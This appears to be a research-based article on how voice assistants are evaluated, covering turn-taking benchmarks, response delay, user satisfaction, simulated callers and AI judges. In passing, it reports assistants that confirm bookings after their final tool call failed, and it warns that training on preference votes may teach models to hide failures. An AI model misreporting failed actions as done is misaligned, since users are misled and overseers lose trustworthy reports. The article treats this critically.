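OpenAI reports that GPT-Live-1 beats GPT-Realtime-2.1 by 30 percentage points on Full-Duplex-Bench, but its preference score in the Speech Agent Arena was only middling among rival products. The arena scores imply that callers would choose it over GPT-Realtime-2.1 only about 56% of the time. Either callers care less about timing than Full-Duplex-Bench's designers assumed, or short calls to book an appointment give them too few chances to notice it.

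### Talking Turns and the first Full-Duplex-Bench

For *Talking Turns*, 11 people, mostly the researchers and their colleagues, talked to Moshi and to a cascade of very small models for about four hours per system. Arora and colleagues then trained a judge model on recordings of people talking to each other. Every 40 milliseconds, it predicted whether the speaker would continue, the listener would take over, or something else would happen.

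Moshi's timing looked good on average. Gaps between speakers took up 12% of its conversations, compared with 32% for the cascade. But the judge showed that Moshi often interrupted where a person would have kept listening, and sometimes stayed silent when the user had finished. When users interrupted it, Moshi gave way 17% of the time, whereas people give way about 60% of the time. A system's average delay can therefore look human even if many of its replies are badly timed.

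The cascade started talking at 37% of users' pauses. People did so at 16% of pauses in one collection of recorded conversations and 33% in another, so it's hard to tell how far the cascade exceeded a normal rate. Both systems said "mm-hmm" very rarely, if at all. On many of the measures, the judge's decisions matched people's less than 80% of the time.

The original Full-Duplex-Bench uses 727 clips to test similar behaviour, as *DiffuPlex* (2026) describes. Its main measure is

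turn-over rate = clips in which the system takes the turn ÷ all clips

A good system rarely starts speaking when the user merely pauses, and usually does when the user has finished. But measuring how often it responds is misleading without also measuring the delay. *D2* (2026) reports that a system called BayLing-Duplex took 86% of the turns it should have taken, but only after an average of 5.6 seconds, by which time most people would have repeated the question.

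### Fast and slow speakers in Full-Duplex-Bench-v2

A badly timed reply can disrupt the next one, which tests on single clips can't measure. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (Lin, Kuan et al., 2025) uses an automated examiner that holds a whole conversation, such as booking a table, and moves on only when the system has completed each step. The examiner has a fast setting, in which it interrupts and says things like "mm-hmm", and a slow one, in which it waits for its turn. All three systems tested got worse as the conversations went on.

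The examiner's pace greatly affected the scores. With the fast examiner, GPT-Realtime scored 4.51 out of 5 and Moshi 2.76 on keeping track of which person or thing the examiner meant. With the slow one, they scored 4.12 and 3.84. A benchmark with only slow examiners would therefore make the two systems look almost equally good at this.

GPT-Realtime also served as the examiner, which may have given it an advantage when it was being tested. Another model assigned the scores, which had a correlation of between 0.59 and 0.69 with those of human raters.

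### Do systems that time well also answer well?

*InteractionBench* measures timing and answers in the same live sessions. He and colleagues played 221 synthetic test items to seven systems. The timing items test pauses, turn endings, interruptions and "mm-hmm". The spoken tasks include logic puzzles and staying quiet while someone thinks aloud. In conversations of more than 20 turns, further questions test whether the system recalls what the user has said and says so when it was never told something.

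| System | Timing | Spoken tasks | Conversation state |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Live | 86% | 68% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 77% | 72% | 88% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 70% | 70% | 67% |
| PersonaPlex | 68% | 18% | 30% |
| Freeze-Omni | 57% | 8% | 35% |
| Cascade with GPT-4o mini | 49% | 76% | 75% |
| Moshi | 41% | 6% | 14% |

Among the six systems other than the cascade, timing and spoken-task scores have a rank correlation of 0.83, below the 0.89 needed for statistical significance. The correlation mostly reflects the difference between three large commercial products and three small open models. Among the commercial products, GPT-Live has the best timing score and the lowest spoken-task score, but the three spoken-task scores are too close to rank.

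Adding the cascade lowers the correlation to 0.36. The cascade has the highest spoken-task score of all the systems, but it failed all 30 pause items because it treats half a second of silence as the end of a turn, and the pauses last 1.5 seconds. A benchmark that uses finished recordings would not test this timing and would rank the cascade first.

Bad timing can also look like bad memory. Ten of GPT-Realtime-2.1's 17 failures on conversation state were missing replies rather than wrong ones.

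GPT-Live's high timing score depends on a slow connection, which delivered its audio to the test computer about 1.5 seconds late. When He and colleagues used the server's clock to remove that delay, the score fell from 86% to 56%. The model had started speaking during 28 of the 30 pauses, but the delay made most of that speech arrive after the user had resumed or finished. On a faster connection, GPT-Live might interrupt more. Some of its early replies are closer to human behaviour than the scoring suggests, because people also often start speaking slightly before the other person has finished.

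### How long people are willing to wait

To measure the effect of delay, researchers have to vary it while keeping the assistant the same. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 54 people in virtual reality talked to nine characters, such as a hotel receptionist. The characters replied after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. Participants controlled the microphone with a button, so the characters never treated a pause as the end of a turn.

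When asked for their favourite character, 57% of participants chose one that had replied after 1.5 seconds, compared with the 33% expected by chance. For their least favourite, 61% chose one that had taken 6.5 seconds. When no sound or gesture filled the wait, participants also found the slowest characters less competent and less engaging than the fastest, and were less willing to talk to them again.

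Participants noticed the difference between delays of 1.5 and 4 seconds, but their other ratings did not differ significantly. The leading voice assistants differ by far less than 2.5 seconds, so this experiment gives little reason to think that saving another 0.2 seconds would make users noticeably happier. The experiment may have been too small to detect a modest effect, though, and people setting a timer may be less patient than people exploring a virtual hotel.

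Some characters filled the wait with a thinking gesture and a phrase such as "Hmm, let's see". These fillers made the longer waits seem shorter but did not significantly improve the other ratings.

In text chat, a delay can make people rate answers more highly. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people the same chatbot with a delay of 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The 2-second group rated its answers 5.76 out of 7 for thoughtfulness, compared with about 6.1 in the other two groups. The 2-second group also found the answers less useful than the 9-second group did. Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, 31% took it as a sign that the chatbot was thinking, and 14% said waiting was fine if the answer was good.

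These results probably don't carry over to phone calls, where nine seconds of silence sounds like a lost connection. The participants were writing slogans or giving career advice at a computer, where they could reread the task while they waited.

Some evidence suggests that people tolerate slow replies if the answers are good. *Too Slow to Be Useful?* (2022) tested a smart speaker whose replies came mostly from human workers and took 18 seconds on average. Most of its nine users found it accurate but slow, and its overall rating was 3.67 out of 5. In HUMANS, the system with the most complaints about slowness also had the highest satisfaction. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live lost little or no support in the arena when extra reasoning tripled its measured delay.

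The evidence on interruptions comes mainly from surveys and company reports. In Apple's survey, being cut off was the most common reason people who stutter gave for not using voice assistants more. The language-learning company Speak told OpenAI that GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80% less often than earlier systems, but the announcement includes nothing about whether the learners were more satisfied. An experiment like Maslych and colleagues' that varied the rate of interruptions instead of the delay would help developers decide how much longer an assistant should wait to avoid cutting someone off.

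## What do users count as success?

An assistant can complete a task and still annoy the user. Task success differs from perceived success, which is whether the user judges that the assistant did what they wanted. Either can occur without the other, but they usually occur together. In HUMANS, systems that completed more of the required steps generally got higher ratings.

| | The user is satisfied | The user is dissatisfied |
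|---|---|---|
| The assistant carries out the request | Anna's phone rings on the first try | Anna's phone rings on the third try |
| The assistant fails | It confirms a reminder that it never saved | It calls the wrong Anna |

### Right answers that disappoint

For *Like Having a Really bad PA*, Luger and Sellen (2016) interviewed 14 regular users of Siri, Google Now or Microsoft's Cortana. Most of them wanted an assistant for moments when they were busy with something else, such as cycling, driving or looking after children. They counted an exchange as a failure if it distracted them from that activity or made them pick up the phone. All of them also counted it as a failure when the assistant put web search results on the screen instead of answering. Those results may well have contained the right answer, but someone who is cycling can't easily read through a page of links.

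Most participants made up their minds about an assistant after it failed two to six times at an important task. One man tried several times to book cinema tickets through Siri, gave up, and then asked only for things he knew would work. If a later version had been able to book tickets, its benchmark score would have risen, but he might never have found out.

People also judged the same failure differently depending on what they had expected. Participants with less technical knowledge tended to expect more at first, while those who knew how hard speech recognition is were more forgiving. One of the most patient users was a telecare adviser who had bought an iPhone specifically to find uses for Siri with his clients. *Are Users Satisfied With Digital Assistants?*, from the University of Dallas, also reports that satisfaction depends largely on how well users expect the assistant to perform.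 A test of the assistant alone can't predict how these expectations will affect a user's rating.

These interviews took place in 2014 and 2015, and language models have since fixed some of the problems people complained about. In *User Interaction Patterns and Breakdowns in Conversing with LLM-Powered Voice Assistants*, Mahmood, Wang and colleagues (2025) connected GPT-3.5 to an Amazon smart speaker and had 20 people use it to discuss medical symptoms, plan a day trip and debate an opinionated AI. The model handled most of the requests that an older assistant would have misunderstood.

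The remaining problems included repetition and "oversharing", or telling people more than they wanted to hear. At a typical speaking rate of 150 words a minute, a 300-word answer takes two minutes, however accurate it is. Mahmood and colleagues recommend a hierarchical structure for spoken answers, which could mean giving the main point first and the details only if the user wants them. People also sometimes had to ask twice. The assistant initially avoided naming brands of medication, but listed some, with a warning, when the person repeated the question. A benchmark that graded only the final answer would not measure this extra effort.

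How much such effort matters depends on the request. In *Understanding User Satisfaction with Intelligent Assistants*, Kiseleva, Williams and colleagues (2016) gave people realistic tasks to do with Cortana. Satisfaction depended mainly on whether the call went through when the task was a phone call, and on how much work the user had to do when it was planning a night out. Satisfaction with a whole task also could not be reduced to satisfaction with each request in it. In one conversation from Cortana's logs, someone planning a weekend in Chicago asked two questions about the weather, then asked for hotels, which one was cheapest, which had at least four stars, and how to get to the first one from the airport. An assistant that handled the first five requests perfectly but then failed to identify the first hotel would score 83%, and the user would have to find the directions themselves.

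### Failures that satisfy

There is much less evidence on how often people are happy with a wrong answer, partly because researchers have to know the answer was wrong when the user did not. People mostly ask about general topics or the news because they don't know the answer, so a fluent wrong reply can please them as much as a right one, at least until they learn more. Such questions are common. *Auditing the Information Quality of News-Related Queries on the Alexa Voice Assistant* (Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos, 2021) cites a 2019 survey of more than 800 smart-speaker owners, in which 74% relied on voice assistants for general questions and 42% said they often sought news.

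Actions can fail without the user noticing. Some callers in the Speech Agent Arena heard an assistant confirm a booking although its final tool call had failed. At home, someone in that position would be satisfied at first and furious after discovering the failure, so their rating would depend on when a researcher asked.

Users seem to know about this risk. All of Luger and Sellen's participants wanted to see complex tasks confirmed on a screen. Placing a phone call was the task they most often refused to give an assistant, because they feared ringing the wrong person. People can also like an assistant without trusting it. Pradhan, Lazar and Findlater (2019) followed seven households of older adults for three weeks, using diaries, device logs and interviews. Participants found the device easy to use but worried about its reliability.

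Some users who notice a failure blame themselves. The less technical participants in *Like Having a Really Bad PA* were more likely to do this, and one blamed himself for storing phone numbers under the wrong headings. Users who blame themselves may well rate the assistant higher than its performance warrants.

Automatic measures can also count a success as a failure. Search engines have long treated a click on a result as a sign that the user found something useful. But when someone asked Cortana whether they would need a jacket tomorrow, it replied that they could probably go without one, and there was nothing left to click. Kiseleva and colleagues call this "good abandonment", and in a click log it looks the same as a user giving up.

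### Three harmless errors and one wrong digit

Standard accuracy measures can be misleading even when success in an exchange is easy to define. Suppose two recognisers transcribe the ten-word request "could you set an alarm for five thirty tomorrow morning".

| Transcript | Wrong words | Word error rate | Alarm set for |
|---|---|---|---|
| "can you set a alarm at five thirty tomorrow morning" | 3 | 3 ÷ 10 = 30% | 5:30 |
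| "could you set an alarm for nine thirty tomorrow morning" | 1 | 1 ÷ 10 = 10% | 9:30 |

The second transcript has a third of the error rate, and the alarm goes off four hours late.

A developer could count errors only in the words that affect the action. For the two words that give the time, the error rates would be 0% and 50%, so the more harmful mistake would get the higher rate. But someone has to decide in advance which words matter, and those words change with the request. For example, losing "the" is usually harmless, but it matters when the user asks for the band The The.

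Exact match has a similar problem with spoken answers. Suppose the question is when the clinic closes on Friday and the reference answer is "5:30 pm". An assistant that replies "They shut at half past five" is correct and sounds natural, but its exact-match score is zero. Token F1 doesn't help, because the reply shares no words with the reference. The wrong answer "3:30 pm" shares one of its two words, so its precision and recall are both 1/2 and its F1 is

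2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5

This scoring gives half marks to the wrong time and none to the right one, "half past five". A language model used as a judge would probably mark that answer correct, which is one reason many newer benchmarks use one. But it would still grade only the content of the answer, regardless of how long the user waited for it.

### PARADISE

In the 1990s, researchers were already looking for a way to include the user's effort in the score. *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) criticised the common practice of comparing a system's replies with a key of reference answers. There may be many good ways to conduct a conversation about train times, and a key is tied to one of them. The paper proposed asking users how satisfied they were and working out which measurable features of the conversations predicted their satisfaction.

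PARADISE first lists the details that the system and the user have to exchange. For a train enquiry, these are the departure city, the destination, the part of the day and the departure time. Task success is the agreement between the details they actually exchanged and the correct ones, adjusted for chance:

κ = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

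If a system gets 90% of yes-or-no details right, where guessing would get 50%, its κ, which adjusts accuracy for chance, is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. If it gets 90% right when choosing among four equally likely cities, κ rises to 0.65 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 0.87 because guessing would get only 25%.

The costs are anything the user would want less of, such as time, the number of utterances, or utterances spent on correcting misunderstandings. The full formula is

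performance = α × N(κ) − (w₁ × N(c₁) + w₂ × N(c₂) + …)

where each c is a cost and each w is its weight. N puts everything on a common scale by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, so that seconds and utterances become comparable. Linear regression on the satisfaction ratings supplies α and the other weights. The regression in HUMANS rests on the same idea, with benchmark items in place of κ and the costs.

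Walker and colleagues illustrate the method with two train-timetable systems. When System A mishears "Torino" as "Trento", it asks the caller to confirm each detail with a yes or no, and the sample conversation takes 23 utterances. System B mishears "Torino" as "Merano" and includes its guess in the next question. The caller corrects the city and gives the time in one sentence, and the conversation ends after 10 utterances.

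They then invented ratings from eight users of each system, on a scale where the lowest rating was 1 and the highest was 6.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who exchanged every detail correctly | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Average κ | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Average utterances spent on corrections | 27 | 10.1 |
| Average satisfaction | 2.0 | 3.5 |

The regression gives κ a weight of 0.40 and corrections a weight of 0.78. The total number of utterances drops out because it adds almost nothing once corrections are in the formula. System A's κ is 0.24 standard deviations above the average for all 16 users, and its number of corrections is 0.69 above. System B is below average by the same amounts, so

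performance of A = 0.40 × 0.24 − 0.78 × 0.69 ≈ −0.44

performance of B = 0.40 × (−0.24) − 0.78 × (−0.69) ≈ +0.44

The less accurate system does better because it wastes less of the user's time. With so few users, the difference is not quite statistically significant, even in this made-up data.

System B's average rating of 3.5 also doesn't show that its users were split, and a company that chose it on this evidence would get a system that failed half of them. The four whose conversations succeeded gave it a 5 or a 6, and the four whose conversations failed gave it a 1 or a 2.

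Adding success and costs together has a weakness, since a quick conversation can make up for a wrong result. That may be acceptable when someone is choosing a restaurant, but a call to the wrong Anna is worthless however quickly the assistant places it. The Cortana study's findings suggest that the weights should differ between the two tasks, and Walker and colleagues warn against applying weights from one task or system to another. They also acknowledge that κ treats all correct solutions as equal, so a system gets no extra credit for suggesting the express train over the slow one.

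Later tests on real systems support the warning. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes a test of PARADISE on three telephone-era systems, for email, voice dialling and train times. PARADISE's predictions were much better on the train data than on the voice-dialling data, and it could not distinguish between different groups of users. *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) reports that researchers by then used PARADISE mainly as a baseline for newer methods.

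### Reasoning well and passing as human

PARADISE doesn't measure how the assistant's voice sounds unless a researcher adds it as a cost measure. Two recent studies tested whether a human-sounding voice is associated with other things people might want, such as good reasoning or an agent they would like to talk to.

For the spoken Turing test in *Human or Machine?*, 28 people recorded short conversations with nine voice systems, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3. Researchers mixed these with conversations between people. In 2,968 judgements, 397 judges listened to recordings in Chinese or English and decided whether the second speaker was a human or a machine. No system passed. Judges took real people for human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese, but they took no voice system for human more than 31% of the time in either language.

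The correlation of 0.05 between passing as human and reasoning accuracy, reported in an appendix, is very weak evidence. Only four of the nine systems had a reasoning score on the other benchmark, and those scores ranged only from 46.6% to 59.2%. With four systems, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.96 to 0.96, so the true correlation could be anywhere from strongly negative to strongly positive.

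Detailed ratings of the same kind of recordings give a better reason to think that reasoning was not the main problem. Thirty-six annotators scored the speakers on 18 features. The systems came close to people in remembering what the other speaker had said and in staying coherent, but did worse on rhythm, stress and emotional expression. They also agreed, thanked and apologised too readily. In one of the paper's examples, a system replied to someone planning five days in Korea, "That's absolutely amazing—fantastic choice!"

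Three experts reviewed these ratings and changed 29% of them, by an average of two points on a five-point scale. The experts knew which speakers were machines, which may have widened the gap between the ratings for people and machines.

The study also provides little evidence about satisfaction. The judges listened to other people's conversations and had no task of their own. The researchers evened out the pauses, which removed any effect of delay. In most of the test conversations, they also told the system to play a human role, but someone setting a timer doesn't need the assistant to seem human. *What Makes a Good Conversation?* (2019) notes that more human-like conversation is not necessarily desirable in every interaction.

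### The agent people would rather talk to

*Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues, 2026) asked listeners about human-likeness and preference separately. The study used 120 replies that actors had improvised as customer-service agents. Six commercial speech-synthesis systems, with eight voices each, spoke the same words. On every trial, listeners heard the customer's previous remark and then two versions of the reply, through a simulated phone line.

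Half the listeners chose the agent that sounded more like a real person, and the other half chose the one they would rather talk to. Both groups heard the same pairs, so the wording of the replies and the audio quality can't explain any difference between their answers.

The first experiment compared the six systems with each other, using 13,649 choices made by 455 listeners. The table shows how often listeners would choose four of the systems over an average one.

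| System | Sounds more like a real person | Would prefer to talk to |
|---|---|---|
| Rime | 68% | 49% |
| Deepgram | 55% | 40% |
| ElevenLabs | 51% | 61% |
| Google | 33% | 49% |

Rime and Google were equally popular as agents, though Rime sounded far more human. The changes between the two questions were statistically significant for Rime, Deepgram and Google, but not for ElevenLabs. Cartesia and OpenAI each did about equally well on both questions, with Cartesia at or near the top and OpenAI last.

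The second experiment, with 199 new listeners and 5,868 choices, compared each system with the original actor. Listeners thought the synthetic voice sounded more human in 19% of trials, but preferred to talk to it in 36%. When the system was Cartesia, they preferred it in 49% of trials, about as often as the actor.

The choice of voice mattered almost as much as the choice of system, as it had in Voice Showdown. On both questions, voices within one system varied about three-quarters as much as the systems did. A test that uses one voice per product could easily rank the products wrongly.

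Girard and colleagues tried three programs that predict how natural people will find a recording of speech. None reliably predicted which agent people would rather talk to. All three rated the actors below every synthetic system, and two gave higher scores to the recordings that listeners found less human.

Listeners tended to favour faster speech and fewer pauses between clauses, both when choosing which voice they preferred and when choosing which sounded more human. More varied pitch went with preference but not clearly with sounding human. These are correlations, so making a voice faster and livelier might not bring the same benefit. The replies were also single turns of 8 to 30 words, not written by a language model, and the listeners had no task to complete. Their choices are good evidence about first impressions of a voice, but the same listeners might care much less about its pitch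 after ten minutes of failed attempts to make a booking.

### Should preference be the standard?

The argument against using preference to measure success is that people can reward an assistant for things that don't make it more useful. In Voice Showdown, users favoured longer answers, and changing only the voice could change how often a model won. More worryingly, users may prefer an assistant that sounds confident even when it has failed. If one assistant says "You're all set for Tuesday" after a failed booking and another says "I couldn't complete that. Please call the clinic", a caller who can't see the calendar has good reason to prefer the first. Developers who train models to win such votes may inadvertently teach them to hide their failures.

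Defenders of preference can reply that for many requests, only the user can judge the answer. Kiseleva and colleagues note that an assistant's answer may depend so much on the user's location and earlier requests that no generally correct answer exists. Outside judges also know little about what a particular person meant. No answer key can establish whether "play something relaxing" worked, or whether a reply was too long for someone with a crying child in the room. Replacing users with an expert measure can also make an evaluation worse, as happened when naturalness scores ranked real actors last.

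Each argument is right about some requests, depending on whether the user has the information needed to judge. Software can check whether an assistant set an alarm for 5:30. If the user prefers an assistant that failed to set it, that preference is evidence about the assistant's manner and should not count toward its reliability. For a medical question, someone with medical knowledge has to check the facts, but only the listener knows whether the explanation was easy to follow.

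Ratings also depend on when users are asked. Users who seem to prefer confident errors may often not know yet that the answers are wrong. Someone who rates a restaurant recommendation at the end of the call can judge only how the assistant presented it. If a researcher asks again after dinner, they can judge the recommendation itself.

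## Which kinds of test come closer to everyday use?

Product logs and diary studies come closest to everyday use, because both can record people's own requests at home over weeks. But a developer can't run a diary study for every software update, and few people outside the companies see the logs. Most evaluations therefore use methods that are easier to run, each of which leaves out a different part of everyday use.

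| Method | What it observes | Cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated callers | Whether the assistant completes set tasks over a whole call | Low enough to repeat for every update | The callers are more cooperative than people |
| AI judges | Recordings or transcripts of finished conversations | A few dollars per hundred calls | They miss faults that people hear, and don't know what the user wanted |
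| Paid participants | People's reactions to a live conversation | A few dollars per person, plus recruiting time | The tasks usually aren't their own |
| Votes in real conversations | Which of two answers people prefer | Low per vote, but requires an app with many users | Voters can't detect every error |
| Product logs | What people do after each answer | Low for the company | Different experiences can leave the same record |
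| Diary studies | Workarounds, habits and giving up | Weeks of work for a few households | People forget to write things down |

Paid conversations are relatively cheap. At the published rates, TalkArena's 7,500 votes cost about $1,900 in participants' pay, and the 776 conversations in HUMANS cost a little over $2,100 before bonuses. Time is a bigger problem, since a developer who changes the software every day can't recruit hundreds of people for each version. Diary studies tend to be small. The seven households that Pradhan and colleagues followed for three weeks were enough to reveal worries about reliability, but far too few to rank two similar assistants.

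### What simulated callers leave out

Few voice tests check what an assistant has done. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (Negi, Rawat and Jain, 2026) surveyed 91 evaluations and found that 13 checked the assistant's actions or their results. Ten of those 13 used a simulated caller or environment. Of the 21 benchmarks that test tasks with a concrete outcome, only five use real human speech.

The best evidence on how simulated users differ from people comes from typed chat. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks from τ-bench, an older text-based benchmark related to τ-Voice. The same customer-service agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

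People made the agent's job harder than GPT-4o did when it played the customer. They wrote short messages 29% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-4o, and often left out details that the agent then had to ask for. People were polite in 15% of their messages, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain, while many simulated customers calmly suggested another approach.

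A developer can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed number of points. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), an agent's success rate on the retail tasks ranged from 67% to 76% depending only on which model played the customer. Seshadri and colleagues also had people play the customer in 18 of the tasks. On tasks where the agent had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 31% of the time with people. Chance explains some of the second difference, because the agent may have failed all five attempts at a task through bad luck.

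The agent also completed 51% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. These conversations were typed, so accents played no part. In a voice test, any errors caused by accents would add to this gap.

Simulated callers can differ from people in more ways when a test uses speech. Wang, Khasanova and colleagues (2026), in *Prompts versus Rules*, examined 20 successful τ-Voice calls and counted 219 interruptions by the caller but only 13 sounds like "mm-hmm". They also asked three language models to write hesitant speech. Two put most of their "ums" at the very start of a turn, and none produced a longer self-correction. Wang and colleagues had no recordings of people for comparison, so they couldn't measure how far the calls were from normal. But a test built this way will rarely include self-corrections such as "seven, uh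 no, seven thirty".

Simulated callers also understand the assistant more easily than real callers do. Ray and colleagues gave τ-Voice's caller the assistant's words as text, so it could never mishear them, and an assistant with a garbled voice would lose no points. The simulated caller's perfect memory and patience also made it easier to serve than most people.

A more difficult simulated caller isn't necessarily a more realistic one. *SpokenUS* (2026) describes a simulated caller with more varied spoken behaviour, which lowered assistants' scores more than other simulators did. Real callers might lower them less, or in different parts of the test. When Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5 mini to behave more like their participants, its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

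To validate a simulated caller, researchers would need to have people and the simulator do the same tasks with the same assistants. They could then compare how people and the simulator speak, how often each task succeeds, and whether the assistants rank in the same order. Zhou and colleagues recommend having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and keeping the conversations used to improve the simulator separate from those used to check it. A voice version would also need people with real accents, using their own devices. *EVA-Bench* (2026) has a more limited check, which reruns calls that ended improperly or in which the simulated caller behaved wrongly. This removes faulty calls but doesn't establish that the rest resemble calls from people.

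### Where AI judges agree with people

An audio-native model can listen to a recording and rate it. In *Audio Judge*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025) found that how well this works depends heavily on whether the model is ranking systems or judging single clips.

The ranking test covered 13 voice systems and used 82 spoken instructions, many of which asked for a particular accent, emotion or speed. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the words, speech quality and tone separately, and the three verdicts were combined by majority vote. The ranking this produced had a Spearman correlation of 0.91 with people's ranking. With 13 systems, the 95% interval is roughly 0.73 to 0.97.

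On pairs of clips, GPT-4o-Audio was often well below people, even with four worked examples in its prompt. Guessing would score 50%.

| Question about two clips | GPT-4o-Audio | People |
|---|---|---|
| Do the pronunciations match? | 66.5% | 69.5% |
| Which speaker is faster? | 55.3% | 77.8% |
| Is it the same speaker? | 70.0% | 83.0% |
| Which English voice is more natural? | 71.0% | 71.0% |
| Which Mandarin clip has better quality? | 74.5% | 78.0% |
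| Which Thai voice pronounces better? | 64.0% | 77.5% |

Without those examples, GPT-4o-Audio chose the second clip as the faster one in 49% of pairs, even when the order was swapped. A judge like this can still rank systems well, because errors on single clips even out over many comparisons unless they favour one system. When people had rated two answers equal, the judges preferred the longer one, so an assistant that gives longer answers could gain an unfair advantage.

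Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge of recordings of Salesforce's customer-support agent. Three people and the model rated 209 recordings from 1 to 5 on eight dimensions. The researchers had deliberately damaged 57 of the recordings. The table covers the other 152, in which the callers were apparently simulated.

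| Dimension | Gemini within one point of people's average | Rank correlation, Gemini with people | Rank correlation, people with each other | People's average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling of accents | 94.1% | 0.07 | 0.08 | 4.86 |
| Audio clarity | 92.8% | 0.04 | 0.07 | 4.59 |
| Speech clarity | 92.8% | 0.02 | 0.01 | 4.47 |
| Natural rhythm and intonation | 69.7% | 0.06 | 0.14 | 3.92 |
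| Pronunciation of names and numbers | 63.8% | 0.12 | 0.12 | 4.73 |
| Sound quality during interruptions | 60.5% | 0.12 | 0.27 | 3.05 |
| Adapting to the caller's pace | 59.9% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 3.88 |
| Overall fidelity | 40.8% | −0.06 | 0.20 | 4.39 |

Sayyad and colleagues conclude that Gemini can serve as a fourth rater on most dimensions, but this endorsement is weaker than it sounds. The human raters' average score for accents was 4.86, so a program that gave every call a 5 would be within one point of the human rating on at least 86% of calls. The human raters also barely agreed on which calls were better, so an automated judge could match their level of agreement and still be almost useless for ranking calls.

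The damaged clips are more informative. When the researchers distorted the sound by clipping the loudest parts, people lowered their clarity rating on all eight clips, but Gemini didn't lower its clarity rating on any. It did lower its rating for rhythm and intonation on four of the eight, which people never did. Most of the other comparisons, with seven or eight clips each, are too small to reveal a difference.

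Changing the judge can also look like a change in the assistant. On the same recordings, Gemini 3.1 Pro rated audio clarity 1.5 points lower than people did, on average, so a developer who switched from human raters to Gemini would see clarity scores drop even if the calls were just as clear. Using a model is still attractive because it saves time, since having three people rate a hundred five-minute calls takes about 35 hours.

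The largest of these studies, *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026), comes from the voice company Hume AI. It contains 785,679 human ratings of synthetic speech and 48,053 of speech-to-speech systems, but compares people with AI judges only on synthetic speech. People and AI judges agreed most when there was a known answer to check, such as whether the voice had read a number correctly. For expressiveness, the average correlation between the two was 0.47. It fell to 0.25 without the tests whose text or instructions revealed the intended emotion. Agreement was also low on whether a voice suited an acting role or still sounded like the same person.

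Ayllon and colleagues also gave audio models questions with known answers. The best model chose the clip with the stronger emotion 88.5% of the time, but no model correctly identified the emotion in a single clip, from 48 options, more than 22.7% of the time. The best general-purpose model correctly identified whether two clips had the same speaker 69% of the time, compared with 89.5% for a program built for that task.

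Both companies stand to benefit from their conclusions. Salesforce would save money by replacing its raters, and Hume offers customers evaluations based on human ratings, according to its announcement, *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* (2026). But their results are compatible, and smaller studies support using AI judges for narrow questions. In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026), Gemini used only transcripts and agreed with most listeners about whether speech was gibberish on 36 of 40 clips. In *MSI-Bench* (2026), an AI judge agreed with people on 82.6% of pass-or-fail checks, slightly more often than people agreed with each other, although the people had seen the judge's reasons.

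An AI judge can therefore replace most human marking of whether an assistant gave the right closing time or followed an instruction, but people still need to judge whether a voice is pleasant and whether they would use the assistant again. For Zhou and colleagues' typed conversations, GPT-5.1 rated the agent as far more human-like than the people who had talked to it did.

### How product logs reveal dissatisfaction

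Companies rarely ask users for ratings because frequent requests are annoying. Instead, they look at what users do after the assistant responds. *A scalable framework for learning from implicit user feedback* (2020) lists common signs of dissatisfaction, all of which can also have other causes.

| What the user does | Possible problem | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrases the request | The assistant misunderstood | The user wants something slightly different |
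| Interrupts the reply | It is wrong or too long | The user has heard enough |
| Cancels the action | It was the wrong song or alarm | Plans changed |
| Abandons the task halfway | The user gave up | The doorbell rang |

Developers can estimate satisfaction better by combining signs such as interruptions and repeated requests. An interruption followed within seconds by nearly the same request is much stronger evidence of dissatisfaction than either alone. *Proceedings of the 17th Dutch-Belgian Information Retrieval Workshop* (2018) includes research, partly done at Microsoft, that predicted satisfaction with smart speakers from the sequence of things a user was trying to do.

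*Large-scale Hybrid Approach for Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Agents* (Park, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) gives an unusually detailed account of how Amazon did this for the old Alexa. After a tiny share of requests, Alexa asked, "Did I answer your question?" In a sample of 4,729 yes-or-no replies, trained annotators agreed with the user 97.4% of the time. The chance-corrected figure, κ, was 0.79, which implies that about 93% of the replies were "yes", so most of that agreement would be expected by chance. Alexa also didn't ask people who had interrupted it or told it to stop, so the sample left out many of the least satisfied users.

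Park and colleagues then trained models to estimate satisfaction when there was no reply. When their best system flagged a user as dissatisfied, it was correct about 81% of the time, but it missed 40% of the dissatisfied cases.

Silence is the hardest case to interpret, because the log entry is the same whether the user got what they needed or gave up on the assistant. Someone who asks when the clinic closes on Friday, hears "half past five" and says nothing more may have what they need. Or they may have realised that the assistant meant a different clinic and picked up their phone to search.

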